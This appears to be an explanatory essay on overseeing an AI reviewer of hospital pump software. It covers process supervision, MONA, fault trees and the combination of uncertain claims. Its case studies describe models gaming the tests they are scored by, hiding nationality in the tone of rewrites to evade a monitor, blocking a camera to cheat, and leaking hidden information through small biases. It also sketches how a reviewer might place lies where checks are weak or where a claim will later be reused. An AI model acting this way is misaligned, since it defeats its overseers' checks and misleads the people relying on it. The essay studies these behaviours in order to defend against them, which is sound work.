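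If both verdicts are equally likely at the start, A is 1, and if the model is still wrong 10 percent of the time after reasoning, B is about 0.47. In math, sound steps nearly determine the answer, so C might be 0.1. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If C were 0.6, the formula would not guarantee any. Outcome labels can therefore teach a model to check steps when sound steps and good outcomes go together. When they don't go together, or when the model can guess the verdict without looking at the steps, a trainer has more reason to pay for step labels.

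Results on tasks where a model searches for information or uses software tools fit this account. Success on these tasks depends less directly on each step, and the same training raised the Qwen3-4B model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. A pump review is probably more like these tasks than like school math, because a careless review can still reach the right verdict about a safe update.

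### Approval without reward for results

Training can reward a model for using accurate steps in a plan that its trainers would reject, so the safety case for process supervision is separate from the case for accuracy. Suppose the pump reviewer writes the tests that the update must pass, then earns a reward if its corrected version passes them. It can raise its chance of reward by writing easy tests. Also rewarding the reviewer for writing correct tests does not remove this incentive, because ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) still credits an early step with later rewards.

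*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to remove it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it credits each step only with its own reward, not with later ones. An overseer supplies the foresight by judging, before seeing any results, how useful the step is likely to be.

Suppose an engineer gives thorough tests a reward of 0.8 and easy tests 0.6, but the thorough tests lead to a later reward of 0.5 and the easy tests to a later reward of 1. Ordinary training adds the later reward, so it favors the easy tests by 1.6 to 1.3. MONA counts only the engineer's reward, so it favors the thorough tests. This works if the engineer finds the easy tests less useful, even without realizing that they are a way to cheat. For the same reason, the model gets no extra reward for a multi-step plan if the overseer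 cannot see the point of it.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings designed to encourage such plans. In two of them, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether they credited early steps with the rewards from later ones.

In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all expected the same output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

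In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, describing a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

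The third setting was a simple grid game in which the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original experiment's published data. The ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5 percent of games. The agent trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated, and it did the intended task in 99.9 percent of games.

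Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game, in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude and MONA to prevent it. The bidders tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, even with ordinary training, so the experiment was inconclusive.

### What MONA costs

MONA gives up good plans along with bad ones if the overseer can't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues judged that the systems of early 2025 were too weak to need MONA, and recommended more monitoring for them.

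The loss depends on the overseer's foresight. The MONA paper proves that there would be no loss if the overseer had perfect foresight, and that an overseer who can correctly estimate how well an expert would do after each step would produce a model at least as good as that expert. The steps also have to be small, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming test, a model could still cheat by writing code that returned the expected outputs. The paper advises keeping each step safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm by itself, much as the hospital group tries to keep each claim within the trust bound.

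Showing the overseer what happens after a step, to improve its foresight, can bring the cheating back. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the result when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The model being trained learned to hide nationality in its tone again, because the copy responded to it. Even expert forecasters could cause this problem. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden nationality, they would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the step without knowing why.

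Real overseers are also far from perfect. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with a small model that had learned to predict good and bad behavior from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Heath also used at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once.

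### When the written steps are not the real reasons

Process supervision rewards the steps a model writes, but those steps may not determine its answer. The loan experiment is a clear example, because the rewritten application contained no statement that nationality mattered.

The monitor's penalty for honesty probably did not cause this. *MONA three month later* describes a run in which the researchers had accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model would have been rewarded for mentioning nationality. It hid the information anyway, and the results were almost the same. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so it never discovered that doing so would be rewarded. They also cite research that found the written reasoning of such models often unfaithful by default. If they are right, training a model not to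 write about deception, and later rewarding it for results that deception helps to achieve, might produce a model that deceives without ever mentioning it.

Fan and colleagues' formula doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a model's reasoning must contain information about the steps, not that a reader could find it there.

Steps that don't reflect the reviewer's real reasons do little harm if the hospital group checks every step, including the one that combines the others, because those checks don't depend on the reviewer's motives. The real reasons matter when the group accepts steps without checking them because the reviewer's reasoning has looked sound before.

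### Pleasing the grader

A model trained on a grader's rewards may learn to produce what the grader rewards rather than to do the task well. The two can look identical in training. One possible test is to teach a model that its grader rewards one behavior and its users want another, then see which one it does.

Step rewards don't remove this danger, because they come from a grader too. A model may even learn more about what the grader favors, since it gets a score for every step instead of one for the whole solution. MONA doesn't remove the danger either. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. It loses only the incentive to use that step to set up later ones.

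A pump reviewer trained in this way might write whatever its grader tended to approve, such as confident references to safety standards. The hospital's engineers should be wary of using the same grader, or a similar one, to check the reviewer's claims, because a high score would show that the training had worked without showing that the claims are true.

### Blaming the right step

Step rewards can also reinforce the wrong behavior if the grader marks the wrong step as the error. Suppose the reviewer misreads a drug's maximum rate early in its argument, but the number looks plausible. Five steps later, it correctly calculates from that number that a full bag would empty in four minutes. A grader that checks the steps in order may accept the misreading and reject the calculation.

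Some faults show only when a grader asks whether the next step can rest on the current one. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a grader that asks only whether each step follows from the earlier ones cannot always find where such a fault first appears, however well it judges. The paper's method asks both questions, looks more closely where the answers disagree, and then compares the steps that could have caused the error. It located first errors better than strong existing methods in several kinds of reasoning, including medical questions.

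Sometimes each step is acceptable on its own but the combination is faulty. In the programming experiment, the ordinarily trained model's tests were each correct, so a grader who checked them one at a time had no reason to reject any, but together they tested almost nothing. MONA removed the incentive to write such a set, but an overseer who approves each test separately could still accept one if it arose by accident.

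## Putting the checked claims back together

The pump update may be unsafe even if all 60 sub-claims about it pass their checks. The checks may have missed a few false claims. The claims may also all be true but misleading together, or the list may leave out something that safety depends on.

### How small doubts add up

A passed check usually leaves some doubt. Suppose an engineer thinks a sub-claim is 90 percent likely to be true, then tests it with a check that catches 90 percent of false claims and passes every true one. If the claim passes, the chance that it is false falls from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent.

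A 99 percent chance of being true is reassuring for one claim, but much less so for many. If 100 independent claims each have that chance, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For 60 claims it is about 55 percent. For all 100 to be true with 99 percent probability, each would have to be about 99.99 percent likely to be true.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the claims are independent, which is unlikely when they all concern the same software. If each of 100 claims is 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true can be as high as 99 percent or as low as zero. It is 99 percent if the only possible error is a misunderstanding that would make every claim false at once, and zero if exactly one claim is always false, with each equally likely to be the false one.

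One rule covers all these cases. Let U be a claim's uncertainty, meaning the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion,

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n).

The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the chance that it is false is never more than the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this result to the philosopher Patrick Suppes. It adds that if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, the conclusion's chance of being false can be as high as the full sum.

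The hospital group can include the combining steps in this calculation by treating their soundness as another premise. Suppose formal proofs and repeated tests have reduced the uncertainty of each of the 60 claims to 0.01 percent, but the group is only 90 percent sure that all six combining steps in the tree are sound. The conclusion's uncertainty could then be as high as 10.6 percent. Halving the uncertainty of each claim would lower that limit to 10.3 percent, while halving the uncertainty about the combining steps would lower it to 5.6 percent.

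The plain sum is too pessimistic when some claims can substitute for others. The logicians Ernest Adams and Howard Levine refined it by giving each premise a weight. The weight is 1 if the argument cannot do without the premise and 0 if the argument never needs it. If the argument would survive losing either of two premises but not both, each has a weight of one half.

For example, suppose a pump survives a power cut if it switches to battery power and at least one of its two batteries works. The group puts the uncertainty at 1 percent for the switch and 10 percent for each battery. The plain sum is 21 percent and the weighted sum is 11 percent. The weighted sum is correct if the batteries always fail together and never at the same time as the switch. If all three parts fail independently, the true figure is about 2 percent.

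### The lottery and preface paradoxes

Philosophers have long argued about whether someone who reasonably believes each of many claims should also believe that all of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes two puzzles that make the question hard to answer.

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose it is reasonable to believe anything that is at least 99 percent likely. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, it is then reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If reasonable beliefs can always be combined, it is also reasonable to believe that every ticket will lose, although one is certain to win. In this extreme case, no two of these beliefs can be wrong together, so their 1 percent chances of error add up to 100 percent.

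David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, does not need a threshold. The mathematician Raymond Wilder apologized in the preface of a textbook for the errors in it. He presumably believed each statement in the book, but he also believed they were not all true. A later reprint had three pages of corrections. The pump review is more like Wilder's book than like the lottery. The engineers have good reason to believe each claim they passed, but they also have good reason to doubt that all 60 are true if earlier reviews of this size turned out to contain errors.

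Kyburg answered that someone who believes each of several claims need not believe that all of them are true together. On this view, nobody should believe a contradiction, but a reasonable person can hold a large set of beliefs that cannot all be true. Critics ask why anyone should then try to resolve a paradox, which is a small set of plausible statements that cannot all be true. One possible reply is that the size of the set matters. If two tests of the same alarm give conflicting results, the engineers know where to look for the mistake, but if they only expect one of 60 claims to be wrong, they have no particular claim to give up.

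A harder case for Kyburg is a logic student who must pick 100 truths from a list of statements that are each either a logical truth or a contradiction. The student believes each answer but, out of modesty, also believes that at least one is wrong. If an answer is wrong, the student believes a contradiction, and if all the answers are right, the belief that one is wrong is itself a contradiction. Kyburg's distinction between having inconsistent beliefs and believing a contradiction therefore does not help the student.

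The other main reply to the lottery paradox is that only a probability of 100 percent is enough for belief. This avoids the contradiction, but the engineers could then believe almost nothing about real pumps. It also does not resolve the preface paradox, which does not involve a threshold.

Makinson's *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* offers a more useful compromise, which partly restores the joining of beliefs as a "lossy" rule. People may join uncertain claims, but they lose some certainty when they do, up to the sum of the claims' uncertainties. The hospital group can follow this rule without settling the philosophical dispute, as long as it records how sure it is of each claim. If it records only "pass" or "fail", a judgment that combines 60 passes will look certain.

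### True events in a misleading order

A conclusion can also be false when every claim beneath it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent toward Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, and the blame shifts to Amy even though every event in the summary happened.

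Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 cases based on books and television episodes. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, break an accurate summary into events. They then shuffled the events and had the model write a new summary in which each event followed from the last. Each case has four of these false summaries. The easiest has 80 to 90 percent of its event pairs in the wrong order, and the hardest has 5 to 15 percent.

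The researchers then tested how well three automated methods, all using GPT-4o-mini, could tell the accurate summaries from the lies by comparing each summary with the source text. One method, FactScore, splits a summary into single facts and calculates the share that the source text supports. In the table, a score of 50 is chance level and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
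|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore, checking one fact at a time | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| Reading the whole summary | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, checking facts and their order | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FactScore did no better than chance because shuffling the events leaves the individual facts true. DoveScore, the researchers' own method, separates events from descriptions that do not depend on time, such as a character's job. It checks both kinds against the source, then lists the correct events in the source's order and again in the summary's order. It turns the share of event pairs that are in the same order in both lists into a score between 0 and 1, and multiplies the score for events by it.

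Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all correct, but 30 percent of the pairs of events are in the wrong order. FactScore would give it a perfect 1. DoveScore would give it 0.8 × 0.7 for the events and 0.2 for the descriptions, or 0.76 in total.

Checking the order was a large improvement on FactScore, but it was barely better than having the same model read the whole summary. Putting events in order is difficult, and a mistake there could easily cause the checker to miss a lie that reverses only a few pairs of events. The test is also limited because a language model wrote all the lies and they are all in English. But the fault in fact-by-fact checking does not depend on the model, because even a perfect checker that ignored order would give the true story and the shuffled one the same score.

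The order of events can matter just as much in a pump test. Suppose a report correctly lists an alarm sounding, a nurse arriving and the pump stopping. Readers will probably assume that the alarm brought the nurse, who stopped the pump. But the pump's log might show that the pump stopped first, four minutes before the alarm sounded.

### True facts about different things

True facts can also mislead when they are about different people. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked language models to write short biographies from Wikipedia passages, using names that each belonged to several people. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure, so the biography describes no real person. FactScore still gives it 100 percent, because Wikipedia supports each fact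 for one Dick Hanley or the other.

Chiang and Lee fix this by grouping the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checking the whole group against that one person's page. When people scored the biographies this way, Llama-13b-chat's average fell from 94.8 to 78.4 percent. The average for another model, Tulu, fell only from 91.9 to 83.2 percent, which moved it from below Llama to above it. ChatGPT's fell the least, from 98.3 to 92.1 percent, because it usually made clear that it was describing different people.

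An automated version of the method ranked the three models in the same order but was less strict. It took about 9 points off Llama's score, while the human raters took off about 16. These are old models, and newer ones may mix people up less often. But a test that checks each fact separately would still miss any mix-ups that occurred.

The pump review could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the group owns two models of pump, and engineers test the dose limits on one and the alarms on the other. Both tests pass, but there may be no model on which the dose limits and the alarms both work. Naming the model in each claim makes clear which one the engineers tested, but someone still has to notice that the names differ.

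Grouping facts by subject does not reveal every false connection. Chiang and Lee give the example of a claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and only the causal link between them is false.

### How readers fill in the gaps

Readers often supply the connection themselves when the text leaves it out, and newer research suggests that language models do too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 1,090 rumors from six news events. Each model read a set of social media posts made from truthful material and arranged to suggest a rumor. It first interpreted the posts without having seen the rumor, then judged whether they supported the rumor.

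Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumors more than 65 percent of the time. One rumor was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first person killed in the attack on the French newspaper Charlie Hebdo. The posts placed him near the start of the attack and later reported his death, but did not show who died first. In another case, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned 13 people, and a model took this to be the number of hostages. Some of the rumors may have been true, but the posts did not show that they were.

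A second opinion helped little. When five copies of a model voted, the majority accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 percent of the rumors, depending on the group of models. A judge model that read the posts and all five copies' reports accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 percent. All five copies could make the same assumption, in which case the judge read five confident explanations of it.

Hu and colleagues also looked for the post that influenced each model most. Removing it reversed the verdict on 15.5 percent of the misleading sets, compared with 4.8 percent when they removed a random post. But sound arguments produced similar patterns of influence in artificial cases where the researchers knew all the facts, so influence alone cannot show which arguments to distrust.

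The proposed check instead tests whether any post would establish the rumor if the post were accurate. Another model labels each post as establishing the rumor, only suggesting it, counting against it or having no bearing on it. The system warns when the posts strongly promote the rumor but none establishes it. Giving this assessment to four models raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

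The check is too strict for some sound arguments because it looks for one post that settles the claim and does not combine several. When the researchers built sets of posts in the same way around claims that were not rumors, 61 percent of those sets had no post that settled the claim. The hospital group could not use the check on its main conclusion, since no single sub-claim establishes that the update is safe, but it could use the check on narrower claims that one result should settle. For example, if the reviewer writes that the alarm sounds before the bag is empty, the group can ask which test result establishes that.

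### Choosing which truths to show

A reviewer can mislead people about one question while implying nothing false about the question it was asked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debater assigned to argue that a bridge is unsafe. The debater makes only correct claims and the judge reaches the right verdict, but the evidence all suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody challenges that suggestion because the question wasn't about the cause.

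The paper proves that this can happen in a mathematical model of debate. The debater states a probability at each step, and an opponent can challenge any figure too far from the truth. The debater shifts every figure slightly up or down, depending on the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. If each shift is less than a quarter of the error the judge would punish, it hardly affects who wins. Yet the shifts together can reveal the hidden answer, because the information they carry grows with the number of rounds.

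The proposed repair lets the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds as well as the error in a single round. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, while a steady shift remains. The formulas imply that an average over 256 rounds can expose shifts a quarter the size of the error that the judge would punish in one round. Exposing shifts half that size takes four times as many rounds, and longer stretches are more work for the judge to check.

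These are theorems about a simplified debate, and nobody has yet tested them on people. They measure how much information the debater can pass on, not how far it can persuade a judge. The repair depends on comparing the debater's figures with independent measurements. It does not extend easily to the bridge, where the debater's influence comes from choosing which true facts to mention.

If the pump reviewer reports only some of its tests, the hospital group can ask for all the results. It can also have a second reviewer present the strongest true evidence for a different interpretation. For example, if the first reviewer illustrates the old version's faults only with cases in which a nurse made a mistake, the second could look for cases in which the pump failed on its own.

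### Testing the combining step

True sub-claims can fail to support the overall conclusion, most directly when the step that combines them is false, as it would be if version 5 mixed up two patients' drug orders. The engineers would not find this problem by rechecking the sub-claims, however carefully they did so.

The group can look for missing claims by assuming that every sub-claim is true and the conclusion is false, then explaining how that could have happened. For example, a nurse might be asked to suppose that version 5 has injured a patient even though the dose limits, alarms, batteries and stored settings all worked. The nurse would have to think about the other steps between a doctor's order and the patient's vein. For each explanation, the group either finds a sub-claim that rules it out or adds one.

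The group should also remove each sub-claim in turn and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it seems to, the argument may not need that claim, in which case the group can leave the claim's uncertainty out of the sum. Or the people judging the argument may not be looking closely at how the parts connect.

One way to find out is to take sound arguments about old updates, secretly remove a necessary claim from each, and see how often readers notice. If they notice 60 percent of the gaps, that is well below the 89 percent that the combining step requires. Three readers who miss gaps independently would together notice about 94 percent, but readers from the same department may miss the same gaps.

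Someone who did not do the splitting should also read the whole argument. The person who built the tree knows how the parts are meant to connect and may fill in a missing link without noticing. The new reader should get all the sub-claims and their evidence, and write down what follows from them before seeing the conclusion. This fresh reading is useful, but it cannot be the only test. In MontageLie, reading the whole text worked better than checking separate facts but still missed many of the lies. Most of Hu and colleagues' models accepted the rumor even though they had given their own interpretation before seeing it.

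The new reader should be wary of a fluent explanation of why the conclusion follows. Automated fact-checkers often write a justification for their verdicts, but Kekatos and colleagues found that the field has no stated standard for when a justification is correct. They propose that the evidence should entail the justification, meaning that if the evidence is true, the justification must be true too. Few arguments about hospital wards can meet that standard completely, but the group can still require the reviewer to name the sub-claims behind each sentence of the explanation, and treat any sentence without support as an assumption to check.

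Finally, the group should check the relations between claims as well as the claims themselves.

| Relation | True claims that could mislead | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The dose limits passed and the alarms passed | Whether both tests used the same pump model and the same copy of the software |
| Order | The alarm sounded and the pump stopped | The times in the pump's log |
| Cause | Dosing errors fell after a ward installed the update | Whether the ward also hired more nurses that month |
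| What a number counts | Engineers recorded 13 faults, all of them minor | Whether they recorded every fault or only one kind |
| Selection | Every test in the report passed | Whether the reviewer ran other tests and left them out |

Sixty claims form 1,770 pairs, so the group cannot examine every relation between them. It needs to check only the relations that the argument relies on. To find these, someone can write out each combining step in full sentences and mark words such as "because", "then", "same" and "all". Each relation marked this way becomes a sub-claim with its own check. When a sub-claim passes, the group has less reason to doubt the combining step.

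## Finding stakes that appear only when claims are combined

How much the hospital group would lose is a separate question from whether the conclusion is true. Suppose the reviewer writes one report saying that the pumps' dose limits work and another saying that their alarms work. If only one report is false, the other safeguard still protects patients and the group loses 1 point, or $400,000, but if both are false, it loses the full 100 points.

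The trust bound is still 12 points. Each report's stakes are well below that, and those separate stakes add up to only 2 points. But a reviewer that lies in both reports gains 100 points and loses 12 if caught, so the group has to apply the bound to the two reports together.

Choosing checks for one report at a time gives little protection here. If a lie that passes its check never comes to light, a catch rate of 1/13, or about 8 percent, is enough for a 1-point claim. Two independent checks at that rate would catch at least one of the two lies about 15 percent of the time, and the reviewer would still gain about 83 points on average.

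Installing the update in batches would also reduce the joint stake. Or the group could keep the old alarm software running until it knows the new dose limits work, so that it never relies on both reports at once.

### Working backward from the accident

To do any of this, the group has to know which claims belong together. Twenty claims form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each pair and triple would need about 220 hours, mostly for combinations of unrelated claims, such as those about the battery indicator and the screen font. Sixty claims form 34,220 triples.

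Safety engineers avoid this search by starting from the accident and asking what could cause it. They draw the answer as a fault tree, with the accident at the top. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes the tree's two main types of connection, called gates. Any one event below an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while an AND gate requires all the events below it to happen together.

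A small tree for the pumps might look like this, assuming that with 2,000 pumps someone will sooner or later enter an excessive rate:

- A patient receives a dangerous overdose if either of these happens:
  - A pump restarts without its safeguards after an interrupted installation.
  - An overdose starts and continues, which takes both of these:
    - The dose limit accepts the excessive rate.
    - Nobody stops the pump, because the alarm stays silent or because no nurse is close enough.

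The next step is to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest groups of failures that cause the accident. An OR gate lists its branches as alternatives, and an AND gate combines one alternative from each branch. This tree has three minimal cut sets:

| Claims that would have to be false | Loss |
|---|---|
| A pump that loses power during installation returns to a working version | 100 |
| The dose limits work, and the alarms work | 100 |
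| The dose limits work, and a nurse is always close enough to respond | 100 |

The dose limits, the alarms and the nurses could all fail together, but that set isn't minimal, because the accident would still happen without one of those failures. The first row has only one claim, which engineers call a single point of failure.

The list shows where to put the strongest checks. The dose limits appear in both pairs, so a check that catches 89 percent of false claims about them covers both. If interrupted installation gets an equally strong check, every cut set contains at least one well-checked claim. The alarm and nurse claims then need only a check that catches 8 percent of false claims, the rate required for a 1-point claim. *CSA Tutorial* (2026), a course from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), teaches analysts to use cut sets in a similar way to find a system's vulnerabilities,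 and to check that they built the tree correctly.

Fault trees usually come with probabilities as well. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes an early calculation that gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged NASA from further calculations of this kind until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The probabilities matter less to the hospital group, because a deceiver doesn't fail at random. It can read the same tree and choose the cut set with the weakest checks.

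### When one cause breaks both safeguards

Two safeguards offer little protection if the same error can defeat both. Suppose the dose limit and the alarm take their figures from one dose table. If the table gives a morphine limit ten times too high, the pump accepts the excessive rate and the alarm detects nothing unusual. The tree then has a fourth cut set containing only one claim, "the dose table is right", so a single error can cause a failure that seemed to require two.

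The reviewer is also a common cause, because it wrote both reports. Suppose each report has a 1 percent chance of being wrong through an honest mistake. If the mistakes are independent, both reports are wrong 1 time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reviewer falsified both, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of deception. Reducing honest mistakes would hardly change the figure. Getting one of the two reports from someone whose aims and methods are unrelated to the reviewer's would help more.

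The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows how a backup can fail along with the system it backs up. The rocket had two guidance computers, one of them a spare, as the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson describes in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, in which one computer breaks and the other takes over. But both computers ran the same software, received the same unexpected value and shut down as designed. The rocket went off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began.

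A report that each Ariane computer matched its design would have been true, but it would not have revealed that the same fault could disable both. The group could therefore ask, at every AND gate in its tree, what single event, shared part or shared author could cause everything below it.

### An accident in which the parts worked

Leveson argues more broadly that safety is a property of a whole system, so showing that each component is reliable doesn't establish it. *Engineering a Safer World* defines a component as reliable if it does what its specification requires, and safety as the absence of unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighborhood. A system with unreliable parts can also be safe, if those parts fail harmlessly. Leveson distinguishes accidents in which components fail from those in which working components interact badly, and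 argues that the second kind is becoming more common as designs grow more complex.

Its main example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, or JPL, managed the mission and investigated the loss in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The probable sequence was as follows:

1. The lander unfolded its three legs about 1,500 meters above the ground. Each leg had a sensor to detect contact with the surface, and the jolt of unfolding could make a sensor give a false signal for a few hundredths of a second.
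2. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown when a leg gave the signal twice in a row. It recorded the false signal and never erased the record.
3. At 40 meters, the software tested whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The false signal had stopped long before, so every sensor passed.
4. The software then acted on the old record and shut down the engines. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 22 meters per second.

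The engineers expected the legs to produce such signals, so the legs had not failed. The software treated two signals in a row as a landing, as its specification required. *Engineering a Safer World* concludes that making either part more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft.

JPL found strong support for the objection that a better specification would have been enough. The requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 meters above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40. The engineers left this rule out of the separate software specification, so nobody tested for it. The software met its own specification but violated the spacecraft's requirements. The next lander's team fixed the fault with one line of code that cleared the old record before each reading.

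Leveson accepts much of this. She attributes almost all software-related aerospace accidents to flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do, and she wants specifications to include what it must never do. In a study she cites of 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, the dangerous errors most often came from gaps in the requirements or misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

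The writer of a specification would still have to know what to include. A test on June 16, 1997 had shown the false signals from the legs. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown software without considering those signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there. In 1998 a test of the whole spacecraft might have exposed the problem, but someone had wired the sensors incorrectly. Technicians corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the leg test. A complete specification would probably have saved the lander, but as Leveson argues, completing it required someone to consider the legs and the software together.

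Leveson also doubts that fault trees work well for software, because engineers developed them for hardware that wears out at random, while every software error is a design error. The lander provides mixed evidence on this point. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal. They dropped their concern after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software. The tree had identified the danger, but the check on a single claim was weak. The hospital group would repeat that mistake if it used a fault tree to find the dangerous pairs and then accepted the reviewer's own account of why they were harmless.

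JPL's board had "little doubt" about the cause, but the lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes.

The pumps could have a fault of the same kind. Suppose that when the dose limit detects an excessive rate, it stops the motor for eight seconds and then restarts it, and that the alarm ignores stops shorter than ten seconds to spare nurses false alarms. Both parts meet their specifications, but the pump keeps stopping and restarting without setting off the alarm, and a patient who needs a steady supply of a blood pressure drug gets too little. A tree built only from false claims would miss this, because the claims that each part meets its specification are true. The group can look for such cases by listing every signal that one part sends to another and asking the people responsible for each part what they assume about it.

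### Claims that people reuse for bigger decisions

A claim's stake can also grow after someone has checked it. In March, the reviewer reports that every pump on the cancer ward takes the same battery. The hospital needs this only for a stock order, where a mistake would cost $2,000. In June, an engineer finds the report on file and takes it as evidence that all the pumps are the same model, so testing one is enough. The claim now supports the $40 million decision.

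When the claim was used for the stock order, its stake was 0.005 points, and a 0.04 percent chance of being caught would have deterred a lie. For the pump update, that chance may need to be 89 percent. A reviewer that expected people to reuse its report could lie in March, when nobody had reason to look closely, and benefit in June. The group can guard against this by recording the purpose and stake for which it checked each claim, and checking the claim again before anyone uses it for more than that. The group also has to check that the claim supports the new inference, since two different pump models can take the same battery.

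Spacecraft engineers have made similar mistakes without any deception. Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4, including a function it didn't need after takeoff. The designers had kept this function so the two rockets' software would stay similar, and it caused Ariane 5's computers to shut down. The function had worked on Ariane 4, but that didn't show it would work under Ariane 5's different flight conditions.

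The Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in September 1999, may be another case. Its ground software gave thruster data in English units where the navigators needed metric ones. Leveson reports conflicting accounts of why. The developers said they had adapted an equation from an earlier mission. That equation correctly included the conversion factor of 4.45, but the factor was buried in it, and the new team did not recognize it when they changed the equation for a different thruster. The official investigation instead emphasized that programmers hadn't followed the specification, and another account suggests that JPL never specified the units. If the developers are right, the old equation was correct, but nobody had documented the conversion factor it depended on.

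### Small reliances that add up

Stakes can also grow through repeated small decisions, without anyone choosing the combined result. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". One of his examples was the railroad to Ithaca, New York. Travelers chose trip by trip to drive, fly or take the bus, until the railroad ended its passenger service and the town lost the one form of transport that ran in almost any weather.

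Suppose the pump reviewer recommends each month that the alarms wait two seconds longer before sounding, to reduce false alarms. Each time, it reports that another two seconds will make no practical difference, and the group judges the stake to be 1 point. After a year, the alarms sound 24 seconds later than before, and a nurse who once had a minute to respond now has 36 seconds. The combined stake of the twelve changes could be far more than 12 points, because the last few seconds matter much more than the first few.

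It would help to compare each proposal with the original setting as well as the current one, so that the twelfth report is judged on a delay of 24 seconds. It would also help to keep a running total of the stakes of unsettled claims. If nothing ever happens to reveal a lie, relying on thirteen 1-point claims, even a year apart, exceeds the trust bound. When the total gets close to 12, the group should settle some old claims before accepting new ones.

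### Situations in which no few decisions matter

Christiano's low-stakes setting rules out large joint stakes by assumption, since AI systems in it can do little damage before retraining corrects them. The definition has a mathematical form. Let r be the most that any single decision can cost, let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining takes effect, and let T be the total number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the AI's total loss compared with an aligned system should grow no faster than

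r × k × √T.

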